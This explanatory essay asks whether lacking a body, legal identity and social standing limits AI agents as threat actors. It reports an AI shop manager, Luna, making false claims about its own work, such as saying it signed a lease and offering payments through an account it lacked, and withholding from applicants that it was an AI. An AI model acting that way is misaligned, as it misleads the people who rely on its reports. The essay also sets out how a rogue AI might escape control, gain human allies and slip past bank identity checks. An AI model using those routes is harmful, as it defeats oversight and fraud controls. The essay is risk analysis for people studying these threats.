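# Bodies, Legal Identity and Social Standing: What Human Threat Actors Have and AI Agents Lack

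## What a human benchmark assumes about the actor

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, email, code or payments. People who study catastrophic risk worry that a human threat actor, meaning a person or group that tries to cause a given harm, may direct such an agent. They also worry that an agent may act against the intentions of its developer and user, outside their control, which would make it a rogue AI and a threat actor itself. In both cases, analysts want to know how capable the agent would have to be to cause a given disaster. Since no AI system has yet caused a catastrophe, they usually start with the human thieves, spies and plotters who managed something similar, and ask what those people knew and how skilled they were.

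The human threat actors used as a benchmark also had bodies, identity papers and acquaintances. An AI agent has none of these, but one that works for a willing human can use that person's hands and passport. The lack therefore hinders a rogue AI most, though how much is disputed.

### Benchmarks and thresholds

A human benchmark is a person or organisation whose record analysts use to judge what an AI would need in order to do the same thing. A capability threshold is the lowest level of ability at which an actor could carry out a given scenario. To set a threshold from a benchmark, an analyst picks a scenario, such as the theft of a company's secrets, finds people who have done it or come close, records how skilled they were, and asks whether an AI system matches that skill. Human benchmarks are appealing because almost everyone has some idea what a chemistry graduate can do, whereas most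 readers can't interpret a score on a chemistry test.

AI developers have used the method in their own safety rules. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the thresholds that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had at the time. Anthropic used the term a little differently, to mean a preset level of AI capability that signals more risk and requires stronger safeguards once a model reaches it. One such level was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Another was the ability to do the whole job of a "remote-only" junior researcher at Anthropic.

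The "remote-only" condition removes the body from the comparison, but a remote researcher still has an employment contract, a bank account for her salary, and colleagues who read her messages knowing that someone interviewed her. This hardly matters for Anthropic's purpose, because the company itself would give the model its access. It does matter when someone applies the same benchmark to an AI that nobody has hired. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) describes a similar ambiguity in thresholds across the industry, which often leave unclear whether they concern a model's raw capability or that capability together with its circumstances, such as whether a novice or an expert is using the model.

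*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the policy research organisation RAND, grades attackers by "operational capacity" (OC), a five-level computer security benchmark from an earlier RAND report on protecting AI models. Each level describes a human operation.

| Level | People and skill | Time and budget | What they already have |
|---|---|---|---|
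| OC1, amateurs | One person with limited professional expertise in information security | Several days, up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access to the target |
| OC2, opportunistic professionals | One person broadly capable in information security | Several weeks, up to $10,000 | Personal cyber infrastructure, no access |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with much less expertise | Several months, up to $1 million (far less for an insider) | Major attack infrastructure but no access; for the insider, access to sensitive resources |
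| OC4, leading state-level institutions | 100 people with experience in fields such as cybersecurity, human intelligence and physical operations | A year, up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications |
| OC5, their top-priority operations | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years, up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access from decades of work, legal cover, interception |

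The second column covers what the actor could work out, and the last covers what the actor had before starting. Reasoning alone cannot produce some of the things in the last column, such as the legal cover a state grants its own officers. OC3 includes both an insider and a syndicate of ten professionals with a million dollars. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues group them because a company has to invest about as much to defend itself robustly against either. Access makes up for the insider's missing skill and money, and the insider has it because an employer checked who they were, hired them and came to trust them. So an AI that matched the ten professionals only in skill would still fall short of the OC3 description, unless extra skill could make up the difference.

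Historical benchmarks raise the same difficulty. In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the research project AI Impacts, used the conquistadors to judge whether a small AI could take over the world. Hernán Cortés landed in Yucatán in 1519 with about 500 men and had conquered the Aztec empire, with its several million people, by 1521. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers. Kokotajlo, who stresses that he is no historian, puts their success down to somewhat better technology joined to better strategy and diplomacy, which he traces to experience. If a modest edge was enough for them, he reasons, a modest edge might be enough for an AI. (A reader objected that disease did much of the work. Kokotajlo answered that it had fairly little to do with Cortés's victory and nothing to do with the Portuguese conquests around the Indian Ocean, his third case.)

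Kokotajlo argues that equipment cannot fully explain the conquest of Mexico, because he doubts that 500 local warriors would have succeeded if Cortés had given them his gear, trained them and left. Cortés's physical presence also mattered. If he had kept his cunning but could act only by letter, he could perhaps still have stirred up the cities that resented Aztec rule, but he could not have held the emperor hostage inside the palace. Pizarro's plan likewise depended on getting within arm's reach of the Inca ruler. Kokotajlo concedes that standing may have mattered too, since the claim to represent a large state may have been crucial in getting the two men an audience and some initial respect.

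Researchers on loss of control, the prospect of AI systems operating beyond anyone's power to correct them, use the word "affordances" for part of what the conquistadors had. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) defines affordances as the environmental resources and opportunities for affecting the world that are available to an AI system. A system may have the ability to write and send email, for example, but it cannot use that ability without access to a mail service. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise treats dangerous capabilities and a deployment environment that offers access and opportunity as separate conditions. Evidence reviews do not always cover both. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 studies against eight properties, all of them properties of the system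 itself, including strategic deception, persuasion and autonomous replication.

The affordances in this literature are mostly things a deployer can readily provide, such as internet access, a cloud account, or the computing power that *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) singles out as especially important to measure. Bodies, legal identity and social standing are also affordances, but they are harder to provide. A developer can set up an email account for an agent in a minute but cannot issue it a passport, though it may let the agent work under a staff member's name.

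### Three attributes

Physical presence means being somewhere in a body, able to move things, perceive what is happening there, or be seen and identified. For example, someone has to be at home to let a plumber in, point out the damp patch on the ceiling, and notice if he is about to drill into the wrong wall.

Legal identity consists of officially recorded facts, such as a name, birth, nationality and identification number, that let institutions recognise someone as a particular person. When a student opens her first bank account, she hands over her passport and the bank runs know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which banks and other suppliers use to establish who a customer is before and while serving them. *The Agent Economy* (2026) describes how birth certificates and national identification numbers allow humans to hold bank accounts, own property, enter contracts and be held liable for their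 own acts. Software agents have no such records.

Social standing is the reputation, relationships and positions that make other people believe, help or obey someone. For example, a class goes quiet when the teacher walks in. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) uses teachers and political parties as examples of actors who can be in control without the physical means of intervention that an engineer has over a power plant. Standing differs from persuasiveness, a skill used during a conversation, because it affects people before the conversation begins. It is why parents answer an email from the head teacher and ignore a better-written one from a stranger.

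A person ordinarily has a body, a legal identity and social standing, and institutions use one to check another. *Beyond the Sum* (2025) points out that identity checks rely on physical anchors: a phone in the customer's hand, a government document, biometric data and sometimes an appearance in person. In less ordinary cases, an actor can have some of the three without the others.

An undocumented migrant has a body but no papers that local institutions accept. She can clean an office, carry a box across town or look after a neighbour's children, and the neighbour may trust her completely. But she will struggle to open an ordinary bank account or rent a flat in her own name. Being there in person gets her into trouble if the police stop her.

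A company has no body, but it has legal personality, meaning it can hold legal rights and duties. It can own a warehouse, owe taxes and sue a supplier, but somebody has to act for it. People who propose the company as a legal home for AI agents therefore tend to find that a human is still involved. According to *The Agent Economy*, agents that operate through shell companies or trusts still depend on human directors or beneficiaries. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a new registered form, the "A-corp", for AI agents that take economically significant actions. Investigators could use the registration to trace the human principal, the person on whose behalf the agent acts.

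The novelist who writes as Elena Ferrante has social standing without showing the public a body or identity papers. Readers have bought millions of copies of the books, and newspapers have printed the author's written answers to interview questions. But the pseudonym belongs to a person who can receive royalties, and the publisher knows where to send them. An AI agent writing under a pen name would have no body or legal identity behind it.

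Lacking a body, legal identity and social standing also has advantages, because the things that let a person act also let the police find that person. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 practitioners for *Signals in the Noise* about how outsiders might detect AI systems that have escaped human control. They observe that the usual ways of profiling threat actors were developed around human adversaries, whose associates and communications an analyst can map. A rogue AI has no associates to question, and it becomes harder to trace to the laboratory that built it as it acquires its own infrastructure. An agent can also act at machine speed and run as many copies, which no human can do. The best-known argument that bodies matter little starts from this ability to copy.

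### Karnofsky's argument

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made that argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes. He sets aside why AI systems would turn on people and asks whether, if they did so in coordination, they could defeat everyone else, meaning kill, enslave or forcibly contain them. Earlier writers, notably the philosopher Nick Bostrom, had described how a superintelligent machine might do this with abilities far beyond any human's. Karnofsky wants a conclusion that holds even if AIs are only about as capable as people.

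Karnofsky assumes that the AI has no body but can do more or less the same intellectual tasks as a human, including "anything a human working remotely from a computer could do". He also assumes that training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trains one can run a great many copies. His figures come from a report by Ajeya Cotra that estimated the computing needs of human-level AI by comparison with biology. He assumes about 10^30 FLOP (floating-point operations, or arithmetic steps) for training and about 10^14 FLOP per second to run one copy. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or roughly 300 million copies for a year each. That is over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces and between 5 and 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. These figures assume that such AI arrives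 around 2036, and a later date would make them larger.

The population would then grow, possibly into the billions, because AIs that do human-level work can earn money, rent more hardware, and research ways to run more copies on the same machines. Karnofsky asks readers to picture a huge and fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet, trying to bring down civilisation using only the Internet. He argues that anyone who would worry about them should worry about a large set of AIs without bodies.

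He addresses the objection that AIs lack bodies. AIs could recruit human allies, operate robots and military equipment remotely, and make money through research and trading. In his account, the harder problem for them is that people could switch off the servers. So the AIs need what he calls an "AI headquarters", property under their control where they can run safely, and one of the main ways to get it is through human allies who rent servers and acquire property. Because the place would officially belong to humans, the authorities might find the danger very hard to detect. Some of this would not require an ally, since a customer can rent server time without appearing in person, and an AI could sign an agreement digitally and pay by bank transfer or cryptocurrency.

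In this argument, then, the AI borrows its bodies, legal identity and social standing from others. Allies and remote-controlled machines supply the bodies. Allies also put their names on the leases, and without allies the AI needs a supplier that does not check closely or a bank account that somebody has let it open. The Cold Takes essay lists deception, threats and sincere promises of better treatment later as ways to win people over, but does not discuss how often any of these would work on someone who has never met the AI. Karnofsky calls the whole account of avoiding shutdown speculative.

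The premise about ability can also be read as granting the AI more than skill. A human who works remotely has a bank account, a tax number and references, so "anything a human working remotely could do" might include opening an account in one's own name. If the phrase covers only intellectual tasks, which is how Karnofsky introduces it, the AI has a remote worker's skill but not the account, tax number or references. The comparison with another planet is clearer on this point. Its inhabitants have no earthly passports and cannot turn up at a bank, and they are frightening because there are so many of them.

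Karnofsky also considers a world with few AIs, where a single system hacks into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, recruits a few allies and earns money, until the allies are running a huge number of AIs. To outsiders, this might look like people renting servers for quantitative trading. Because there are so few copies at the start, the argument depends much more on the allies.

His conclusion is about the defeat of a whole civilisation. Risk analysts mostly set thresholds for smaller scenarios, like the theft of one company's secrets or the making of one weapon, where there may not be hundreds of millions of AI copies to make up for what each one lacks. For those scenarios, analysts still have to work out which steps need a body, a legal identity or social standing, who could supply these to an AI, and how much more capable the AI would have to be to succeed with only what others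 supply.

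## Tasks that need a physical presence

Some steps in a catastrophe scenario can be done entirely on a computer, while others need someone to be in a particular place. Sorting them is hard because people use their bodies for several different purposes, and a substitute that serves one purpose may be useless for another. For example, a drone can deliver a contract to a lawyer's office but can't sign it.

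### Four uses of a body

The most obvious use of a body is to move and make things, such as carrying a sofa downstairs or baking bread. An AI agent with money can order much of this work, since warehouses pack and post goods for anyone who pays, and a print shop will turn an emailed file into a sign. For work that no supplier sells as a standard service, the nearest substitute is to hire someone who follows instructions, perhaps through an online task marketplace. Robots might one day do the same work.

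People also use their bodies to perceive their surroundings. Someone inspecting a used car in person might hear a knock in the engine and notice that the carpet smells damp, even if they hadn't planned to check the carpet. Cameras, sensors and a helper on the phone are the nearest substitutes, and they work well when the remote party already knows what to look for. They are less likely to pick up anything unexpected, because a camera shows only what it is pointed at and helpers mention only what they think matters.

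Formal presence may require a person to attend only so that their identity can be confirmed. A notary, for example, is a licensed official who checks a signer's identity papers and watches them sign, so that nobody can plausibly claim later that an impostor did it. Embassies interview visa applicants in person partly so that an officer can compare their faces with their passports. Some places now let notaries work by video, but the signer's face must still match an identity document. The nearest substitute is a representative who attends and signs for someone else. Companies often use representatives, but someone with the legal power to appoint one must do so first.

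Finally, a body exposes its owner to arrest or retaliation, which is part of the reason people believe each other's promises and threats. If a builder takes a deposit from a customer in his own town, she knows that he would have to face her, and possibly a judge, if he kept the money and did no work. A man who comes to a shop to demand money shows the shopkeeper that he can come back, and he runs a risk of arrest that an idle boaster would probably avoid. Sending an anonymous email takes almost no effort or risk, so the recipient has less reason to take it seriously.

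The nearest substitute for this sort of exposure is something else the actor stands to lose, such as money that a third party holds until the job is done. For a threat, the nearest substitute is proof that the sender could already do the harm. An AI agent can in principle offer either, but it can't go to prison, which is also an advantage for an attacker. A rogue AI could lose the computers it runs on, but it could pledge them only by revealing where they are, which it would probably avoid.

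### Andon Market

Andon Labs, a startup that Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund founded in 2023, tests how well AI systems run real businesses. In April 2026 it opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, and put Luna, an AI agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, in charge. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that the company signed a three-year lease, gave Luna a $100,000 budget, a corporate card and an internet connection, and asked it to set up the shop and run it profitably. Luna is not suspected of being a threat actor, but the shop is useful here because its owners wanted to see how much an agent could do and kept track of where people had to step in.

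People did some of the work before Luna started. According to NBC News's *AI is the boss at this retail store. What could go wrong?*, the Andon Labs team set up the technical infrastructure, opened bank and email accounts for Luna, and gave it a list of opening priorities, including hiring an employee to run the store day to day. The team also continued to approve significant purchases. A Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, adds that the company obtained the permits.

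Luna then did a great deal remotely. It researched the neighbourhood, chose the stock (board games, candles, art prints and several books about the dangers of AI), haggled with suppliers and placed the orders. It designed a logo of a smiling moon face and found a muralist on Yelp, a business review site, to paint it on the wall. It bought internet service, signed up for rubbish collection and arranged a security system. It also set the pay for staff, wrote a job advertisement and posted it on the recruitment site Indeed. By Luna's count, more than 100 people applied. It interviewed about 20 of them by video call with its camera off and hired two.

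Luna could buy the shop's internet service and choose the installation date without help, but it needed someone at the shop to open the door. It booked the installation for eight o'clock on a Sunday morning, then messaged Leah Stamm, the Andon Labs employee who was its main contact, to ask whether she could be there to receive the router and set it up.

After the opening, hired staff did the store's physical work. Felix Johnson, the store lead, told NBC News that he waters plants, handles inventory, cleans, puts out the sign and greets customers. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, citing a New York Times article, reports that another employee, Kaia Rivera, unlocks the shop each morning, stocks the shelves and looks out for shoplifters. Petersson describes the company's businesses as having no human "decision-makers", but Fortune (2026) notes that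 people still do the physical work.

Luna can examine still images from the shop's security camera, and from one it worked out that an employee was using a phone during a quiet hour. It then tightened the rules in the staff handbook. But it has also had problems that a person in the room would not. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an *IEEE Spectrum* article reporting that Luna repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asked a clerk to pick it up. At the till, customers tell Luna over a corded telephone what they want to buy. An NBC reporter got stuck there because Luna asked which candle she had chosen and the candle had no label.

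A similar but more expensive problem occurred at a café in Stockholm that Andon Labs runs with an AI manager named Mona. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, relays that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Anyone who had stood in that kitchen would have known it had no stove. Mona could have asked, but it would first have had to suspect that the stove might be missing.

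Stamm told NBC News that some of the lease paperwork legally required an ink signature in front of a notary, so a human signed it. Luna nevertheless wrote to NBC that it handled the full business, including "signing the lease". Employing staff also required a person or company with legal status. Luna chose the two workers, but Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay. Entrepreneur reports that when a worker who had forgotten her credit card asked for a small advance on her wages, Luna immediately offered to send it through Venmo, a payment app, although it had no Venmo account. Workers who can't rely on what Luna says about money can still hold Andon Labs to its guarantee, just as a customer can hold a builder with a local address responsible.

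The false claim about the lease was one of several in which Luna wrote as though it had a body. In an email to an art vendor, it said it "would be happy to come by the studio to discuss". Luna probably made this offer because language models learn to write from text by people, and a small shop owner writing to a vendor might well offer to visit. This habit would be a problem for an AI agent trying to pass as human, since the vendor might accept. Luna also tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan to paint the walls of a shop in California, probably for a different reason. NBC News reports that it seems to have had difficulty with the country menu on Taskrabbit, a site where people hire others for odd jobs.

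People's reactions to Luna depended partly on when they learned it was an AI. By its own account, Luna left this out of the job listing because mentioning it would confuse candidates and put good ones off. Several applicants were wary of being interviewed by an AI, and one could not understand why she couldn't see a face. The muralist did not know at first, and later told NBC News that the experience "felt a bit like a scam", but finished the job anyway. The muralist also asked to remain anonymous, for fear that Luna might retaliate against somebody who opposes AI. Luna had made no threat, and the muralist evidently did not expect it to retaliate in person. So people can fear an AI that has no body, at least when they are unsure what it can do online.

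The shop has done badly financially. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that the balance fell from $100,000 to $61,200. After about five months, according to the German trade site etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), revenue stood at around $20,000, and Andon Labs owed Anthropic about the same amount for the use of the model. That is roughly $130 of revenue a day, whereas Luna had calculated that the shop needed about $500 a day to break even. The real loss is probably larger than the fall in the balance. The rent is $7,500 a month, so five months of rent and the AI bill come to $57,500. If both had come out of Luna's account, the revenue and the money drawn from the balance would have left only about $1,300 for five months of wages and stock, so Andon Labs must have paid some of the costs from elsewhere.

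Most of this failure has little to do with Luna's lack of a body. Luna priced a book that normally sells for $25 at $48, and an SFGate reporter quoted by Slashdot found nothing useful to buy. Petersson blamed lenient management and a lack of business intuition. Luna excused 27 late arrivals, and it needed a good deal of help when it first dismissed a worker, in August. Stan reports that the employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and that Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. Andon Labs asked Luna to search its memory for the policy and to consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, which people at the company reviewed and carried out.

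Physical presence did matter in one part of the staffing problem. Luna approved every request for time off, including last-minute ones that left nobody to open the shop, so it stayed shut. A human manager can make the same mistake, but she can then cover the shift herself. Rivera told the New York Times, "I have to boss the boss more than in a normal situation". *On Running a Real Business*, a post Luna wrote for Andon Market's website, describes a smaller human role, with Luna making dozens of decisions a day, most without human input, and taking questions to a human "Board" when a tool breaks or a capability is missing. Both accounts can be true, because Luna could make most of the decisions and still be unable to fix the ones that go wrong on the premises.

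At Andon Market, the difficulty of having no body was mostly a difficulty of having no legal identity, which Andon Labs solved by lending Luna its own. Luna found people to do its physical work within weeks, using an advertisement and some video calls, and the work was cheap. But the applicants were applying for a real job at a shop with a real address. A company had signed the lease, was responsible for the wages, and had opened the bank account from which Luna paid suppliers. An agent without a sponsor would have to find workers without any of that, so the missing body looks like a small handicap in this case only if the company's support is not counted as help.

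### Whether good instructions make unskilled hands competent

Most adults can stock a shelf after a short explanation, but some of the scenarios that worry risk analysts include manual steps that take far more practice. An AI that needs such a step done has to find trained people or teach untrained ones. If a clear explanation were enough to make a novice competent, an AI with expert knowledge could use almost anyone for the work. Otherwise, it could have an expert's knowledge and still be far less capable than the expert.

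Written tests can't show how much AI would help a beginner do laboratory work. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, note that leading large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, already outperform experts on tests of biological knowledge and of planning and troubleshooting laboratory work. These tests don't measure manual skill or tacit knowledge, the part of a skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. They also don't show whether a beginner would know how to get expert answers from the model.

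Hong and colleagues ran a randomised controlled trial with 153 novices in a physical laboratory. They randomly assigned who could use LLMs and who had only the ordinary internet, so any systematic difference in the results should come from the AI. The researchers registered their analysis plan before they learned which results belonged to which group, and independent judges assessed the outcomes. The researchers describe the trial as the largest public one of its kind.

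Of the novices with LLMs, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without. With about 76 people in each group, this means four people finished in one group and five in the other, a difference that could be due to chance. The more striking result is that over nine in ten people failed in both groups. Results on individual tasks were slightly more favourable to the LLMs. People with LLMs were an estimated 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Values within that interval fit the data reasonably well, so the data are compatible with no effect, a moderate hindrance, or a chance of success more than two and a half times as high.

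The 1.4 figure is hard to extend to whole scenarios. If the chance of success were 1.4 times as high at each of three independent steps, the share of people who finished all three would be about 2.7 times as high. The completion rates showed no such increase. The true gain at each step may have been smaller, or the steps may not have been independent, because the same few dexterous people got through all of them. With about nine finishers, chance may also explain much of the result.

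The trial used models from mid-2025, and models have improved a lot since then. Newer ones might give better help, and people have had more practice at asking for it. In the trial, the novices were in charge and consulted the model when they chose to. A rogue AI directing someone could ask for a photograph after every step and correct mistakes the novice hadn't noticed, which would probably raise the success rate. On the other hand, the researchers provided a working laboratory, which a threat actor would need to find or build. A hired person who doesn't know the purpose of the work also has less reason than a volunteer to persist or to mention that something looks odd.

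For now, it seems reasonable to count manual skill as a separate requirement. A threshold based only on whether a model knows what an expert knows will be too low for any scenario with a difficult manual step, unless the AI can also recruit someone who already has the skill. How much too low is uncertain, and estimating it with much confidence would require repeating the trial with current models.

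### Robots

An AI agent with a robot that could do whatever human hands can do would not need to recruit or teach anyone. Machines have done particular physical jobs for decades, such as welding car bodies on a production line, where engineers arrange everything around the machine. An AI agent would instead need a general-purpose robot that could do many different jobs in places nobody has prepared for it, without a human controlling it remotely.

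Companies' videos of such robots are poor evidence because the company chooses which attempt to publish, and viewers often can't tell how many attempts failed or whether somebody was controlling the robot. Measured trials count the failures too. In Butter-Bench, which Andon Labs published in 2025, language models directed a robot vacuum cleaner through household errands such as finding the butter and bringing it to someone. The best model scored 40 per cent, while people averaged 95 per cent. A summary by the consultancy IntuitionLabs attributes the models' lower scores to problems with orchestration (putting the steps together in a workable order) and spatial reasoning. The vacuum cleaner has no hands, so the test left out grasping and handling, which would add to the difficulty of most physical work.

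The scores are a year old, and models released in 2026 might well do better at the planning. More recent evidence comes from Andon Labs' own shop, Andon Market. In its launch announcement, quoted in blooloop's *Andon Market*, the company said that general-purpose robotics was not quite ready, so Luna hired people. Andon Labs wanted to show the public how much an AI could do without people, so it would have had a strong reason to use a robot if one had been able to water the plants and restock the shelves. However, one startup's choice proves little, and cost may have played a part.

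Neither Butter-Bench nor the shop gives a success rate for a general-purpose robot working unaided in late 2026. An analyst setting a threshold now should probably assume that a person will do any unfamiliar physical job, and recheck that assumption whenever a new trial comes out. Better robots would replace only a person's manual work and some of the observation. A notary would still want to see a person with identity papers, and if the police seized the robot, the AI controlling it would lose a piece of equipment.

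## Legal identity and know-your-customer checks

Andon Labs opened a bank account for Luna because Luna could not have opened one alone. Luna could easily have filled in the forms, but a US bank must form a reasonable belief that it knows who its customer is, and no public authority has ever registered Luna as a person.

### Identity and proof of identity

Under the United Nations definition, a civil registration authority confers legal identity on a person by registering their birth and issuing a certificate, and ends it by registering their death. If nobody registered the birth, another legally recognised authority can confer the identity later.

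Because the definition starts from a birth, software falls outside it, however capable the software becomes. Plenty of humans lack papers too, and the UN puts the number of stateless people at more than 10 million. But a stateless person can apply to an authority that has a procedure for her case, and the UN's approach allows an international body to issue papers to refugees. An AI agent has nowhere to apply. (Saudi Arabia announced in 2017 that it had made a robot called Sophia a citizen, but this was a publicity gesture at an investment conference.)

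The UN defines proof of legal identity separately from legal identity itself, as a credential that national law recognises, such as a birth certificate, identity card or digital credential. Bank staff examine a document or database entry and decide whether it belongs to the person presenting it. An AI agent could hold a copy of someone else's proof, with or without that person's consent, so much depends on how well the bank connects the proof to the applicant.

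### The steps of a check

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the international standards against money laundering. Countries write these standards into their own laws, and banks carry out the checks. As an example of how this works under US rules, suppose Amina wants a personal account and, later, one for her bakery.

The US regulation *Customer identification program requirements for banks* requires a bank to collect a customer's name, date of birth, street address and an identification number before opening a personal account. US persons must give a taxpayer number. Other customers can give a passport number or the number of another government document that shows nationality or residence and carries a photograph or similar safeguard.

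The bank must then verify Amina's information within a reasonable time after opening the account. It can examine an unexpired government document with her photograph, compare her answers with a credit agency's records or a public database, ask other banks for references, or contact her. The regulation also requires banks to have procedures for customers who open accounts without appearing in person, so Amina needs a legal identity but may not need to visit the bank.

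A bank must form "a reasonable belief that it knows the true identity of each customer". It decides how much evidence it needs by assessing its own risks, which depend on factors such as its size, its location and how it opens accounts, so two banks may lawfully ask the same customer for different things. A bank may also rely on another regulated institution's check if that institution certifies each year that it is carrying out such checks. Customers then do not need to repeat the process, but one institution's mistake can spread to others.

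If a bank can't form a reasonable belief that it knows who a customer is, its written procedures must cover when to refuse the account, what she may do with it while the bank is still checking, when to close it, and when to report her to the authorities. The bank also has to compare her name with government lists of suspected terrorists. It keeps her identifying information for five years after the account closes, so investigators can still find her after she has moved her money.

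When Amina comes back to open an account for the bakery, the bank collects the company's name, place of business and taxpayer number, none of which identifies a human being. In *Customer Due Diligence Requirements for Financial Institutions* (2016), FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime agency, observed that banks did not have to know who owned or controlled their company customers, and that criminals and corrupt rulers could therefore use the financial system anonymously.

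FinCEN's 2016 rule added checks on beneficial owners, the humans who ultimately own or control a company. Under eCFR's *Beneficial ownership requirements for legal entity customers*, the bank must identify every individual who owns 25 per cent or more of the company, directly or indirectly, and one individual with significant responsibility to control, manage or direct it, such as a chief executive. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, the US bank examiners' manual, gives the number of beneficial owners as one to five, because at most four people can each own a quarter and the bank must always identify one person in control. Amina fills both roles at the bakery, so she is the only person the bank must identify.

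The US customer due diligence rule requires a company's file to name a human. An AI agent can't be listed as the company's owner or controller because the rule reserves both roles for individuals. FATF's standards also define a beneficial owner as a natural person, the legal term for a human being. The US rule exempts some customers, including regulated banks, companies with securities registered under US law, and foreign government departments that don't do business. Another regulator already has a good deal of information about most of these customers.

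The bank has to verify that the people named as owning or running the company are real, but it doesn't have to prove that they own or run it. It may rely on the customer's statement unless it knows of facts that would reasonably cast doubt on it. The person who opens the account certifies that the names are accurate to the best of her knowledge.

The US government loosened these rules in 2026. Banks previously had to identify a company's owners each time it opened an account. Orrick's *FinCEN grants ‘exceptive relief’ from certain customer due diligence requirements* (2026) explains that, under an order of 13 February, banks must do so only when the company opens its first account, when facts cast doubt on earlier information, or when the bank's own risk procedures require it. FinCEN thinks the change is unlikely to undermine the system, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents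 small businesses within the US government.

In August, FinCEN also permanently ended the separate requirement that US companies report their owners to the government. Greenberg Traurig's *FinCEN Final Rule Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for US Companies* reports that FinCEN will delete what US persons had already reported. Banks must still collect ownership information themselves, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*. But investigators lose a second record to compare with the bank's file, which is based largely on what the customer tells the bank.

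The eCFR section on anti-money-laundering programmes requires the bank to monitor the account after it opens, to identify and report suspicious transactions, and to update its customer information where the risk justifies it. The bank would expect a bakery to receive card payments and to spend money on flour, wages and rent. If Amina's bakery started sending large sums abroad to rent computers, the bank might ask her why. If her answer didn't make sense, the bank could file a suspicious activity report with FinCEN, and US law would forbid it to tell her about the report.

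### What the bank knows afterwards

A bank that has done these checks properly knows that the account belongs to a real person and where to find her, but not who decides how the account is used. Usually the customer decides, so this rarely matters, but it can matter a lot when an AI agent decides instead.

Amina might let an AI agent pay the bakery's suppliers. The bank's file would still be accurate and she would still be responsible for the bakery's account, but the agent would choose the flour and the day to pay for it. If it began buying things she hadn't asked for, she would probably notice before the bank did, provided she read her statements. Andon Labs was more careful at Andon Market, where staff approved significant purchases. In Amina's case, the protection comes from her own attention, which banks don't test when they check her passport.

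Someone could also open an account in her own name and let an AI agent control it, knowing the bank would object. Her passport is genuine and her face matches the photograph, so the bank correctly believes it knows its customer's identity and has met the standard in the regulation. If the bank asks whose money this is, she has to lie, which may be a crime. That risk deters some people. If the bank becomes suspicious, the police can question her, usually hoping she will lead them to whoever is giving the orders. But if she has only exchanged messages with an AI, she may not know it is one, and her evidence may lead only to a rented server.

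The US rule on company control gives job titles such as president and treasurer as examples of people in control. A company director who does whatever an AI agent tells her is still a director, so a bank could receive an accurate form naming her and learn nothing about the agent.

When a customer uses a false identity, the bank is wrong about who the customer is. The documents might belong to a real person who knows nothing of the account, or describe somebody who doesn't exist. Official figures suggest that attempts are common. FinCEN found that about 1.6 million of the reports that financial institutions filed in 2021, or 42 per cent, related to identity and covered $212 billion of suspicious activity. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, received more than 1.1 million reports of identity theft from the public in 2024.

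These figures cannot give a failure rate for the checks, because banks' reports include attempts they stopped and leave out frauds they never noticed. The $212 billion is the value of activity that looked suspicious, which may be far more than the amount actually lost.

Even identity checks that rarely fail might not keep out an actor who can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the probability that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With a 1 per cent chance each time, a hundred attempts give a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. The true figure would be lower because real attempts aren't independent: banks share information about fraud, and a string of similar applications attracts attention. But banks design their checks to keep fraud at a tolerable level, whereas an analyst of catastrophic risk wants to know whether one determined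 actor gets through. Once an actor has an account, the bank's monitoring limits what they can do with it.

### Identity schemes for AI agents

Payment companies have begun to record the agent as well as the account holder. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, registers agents and gives them tokens, which are substitute card numbers that work only within the permissions a cardholder has granted. Visa followed in October 2025 with its Trusted Agent Protocol, under which approved agents cryptographically sign their requests so that online shops can tell them from malicious bots. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, the user signs a digital "mandate" that records what she has authorised the agent to buy.

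These schemes address Amina's case well. A shop or bank could see that an agent made the payment, on whose behalf, and within what limits, and Amina could dispute any payment outside those limits. The schemes don't give the agent its own identity, because each one ties the agent to a person or company whose bank has already checked who they are.

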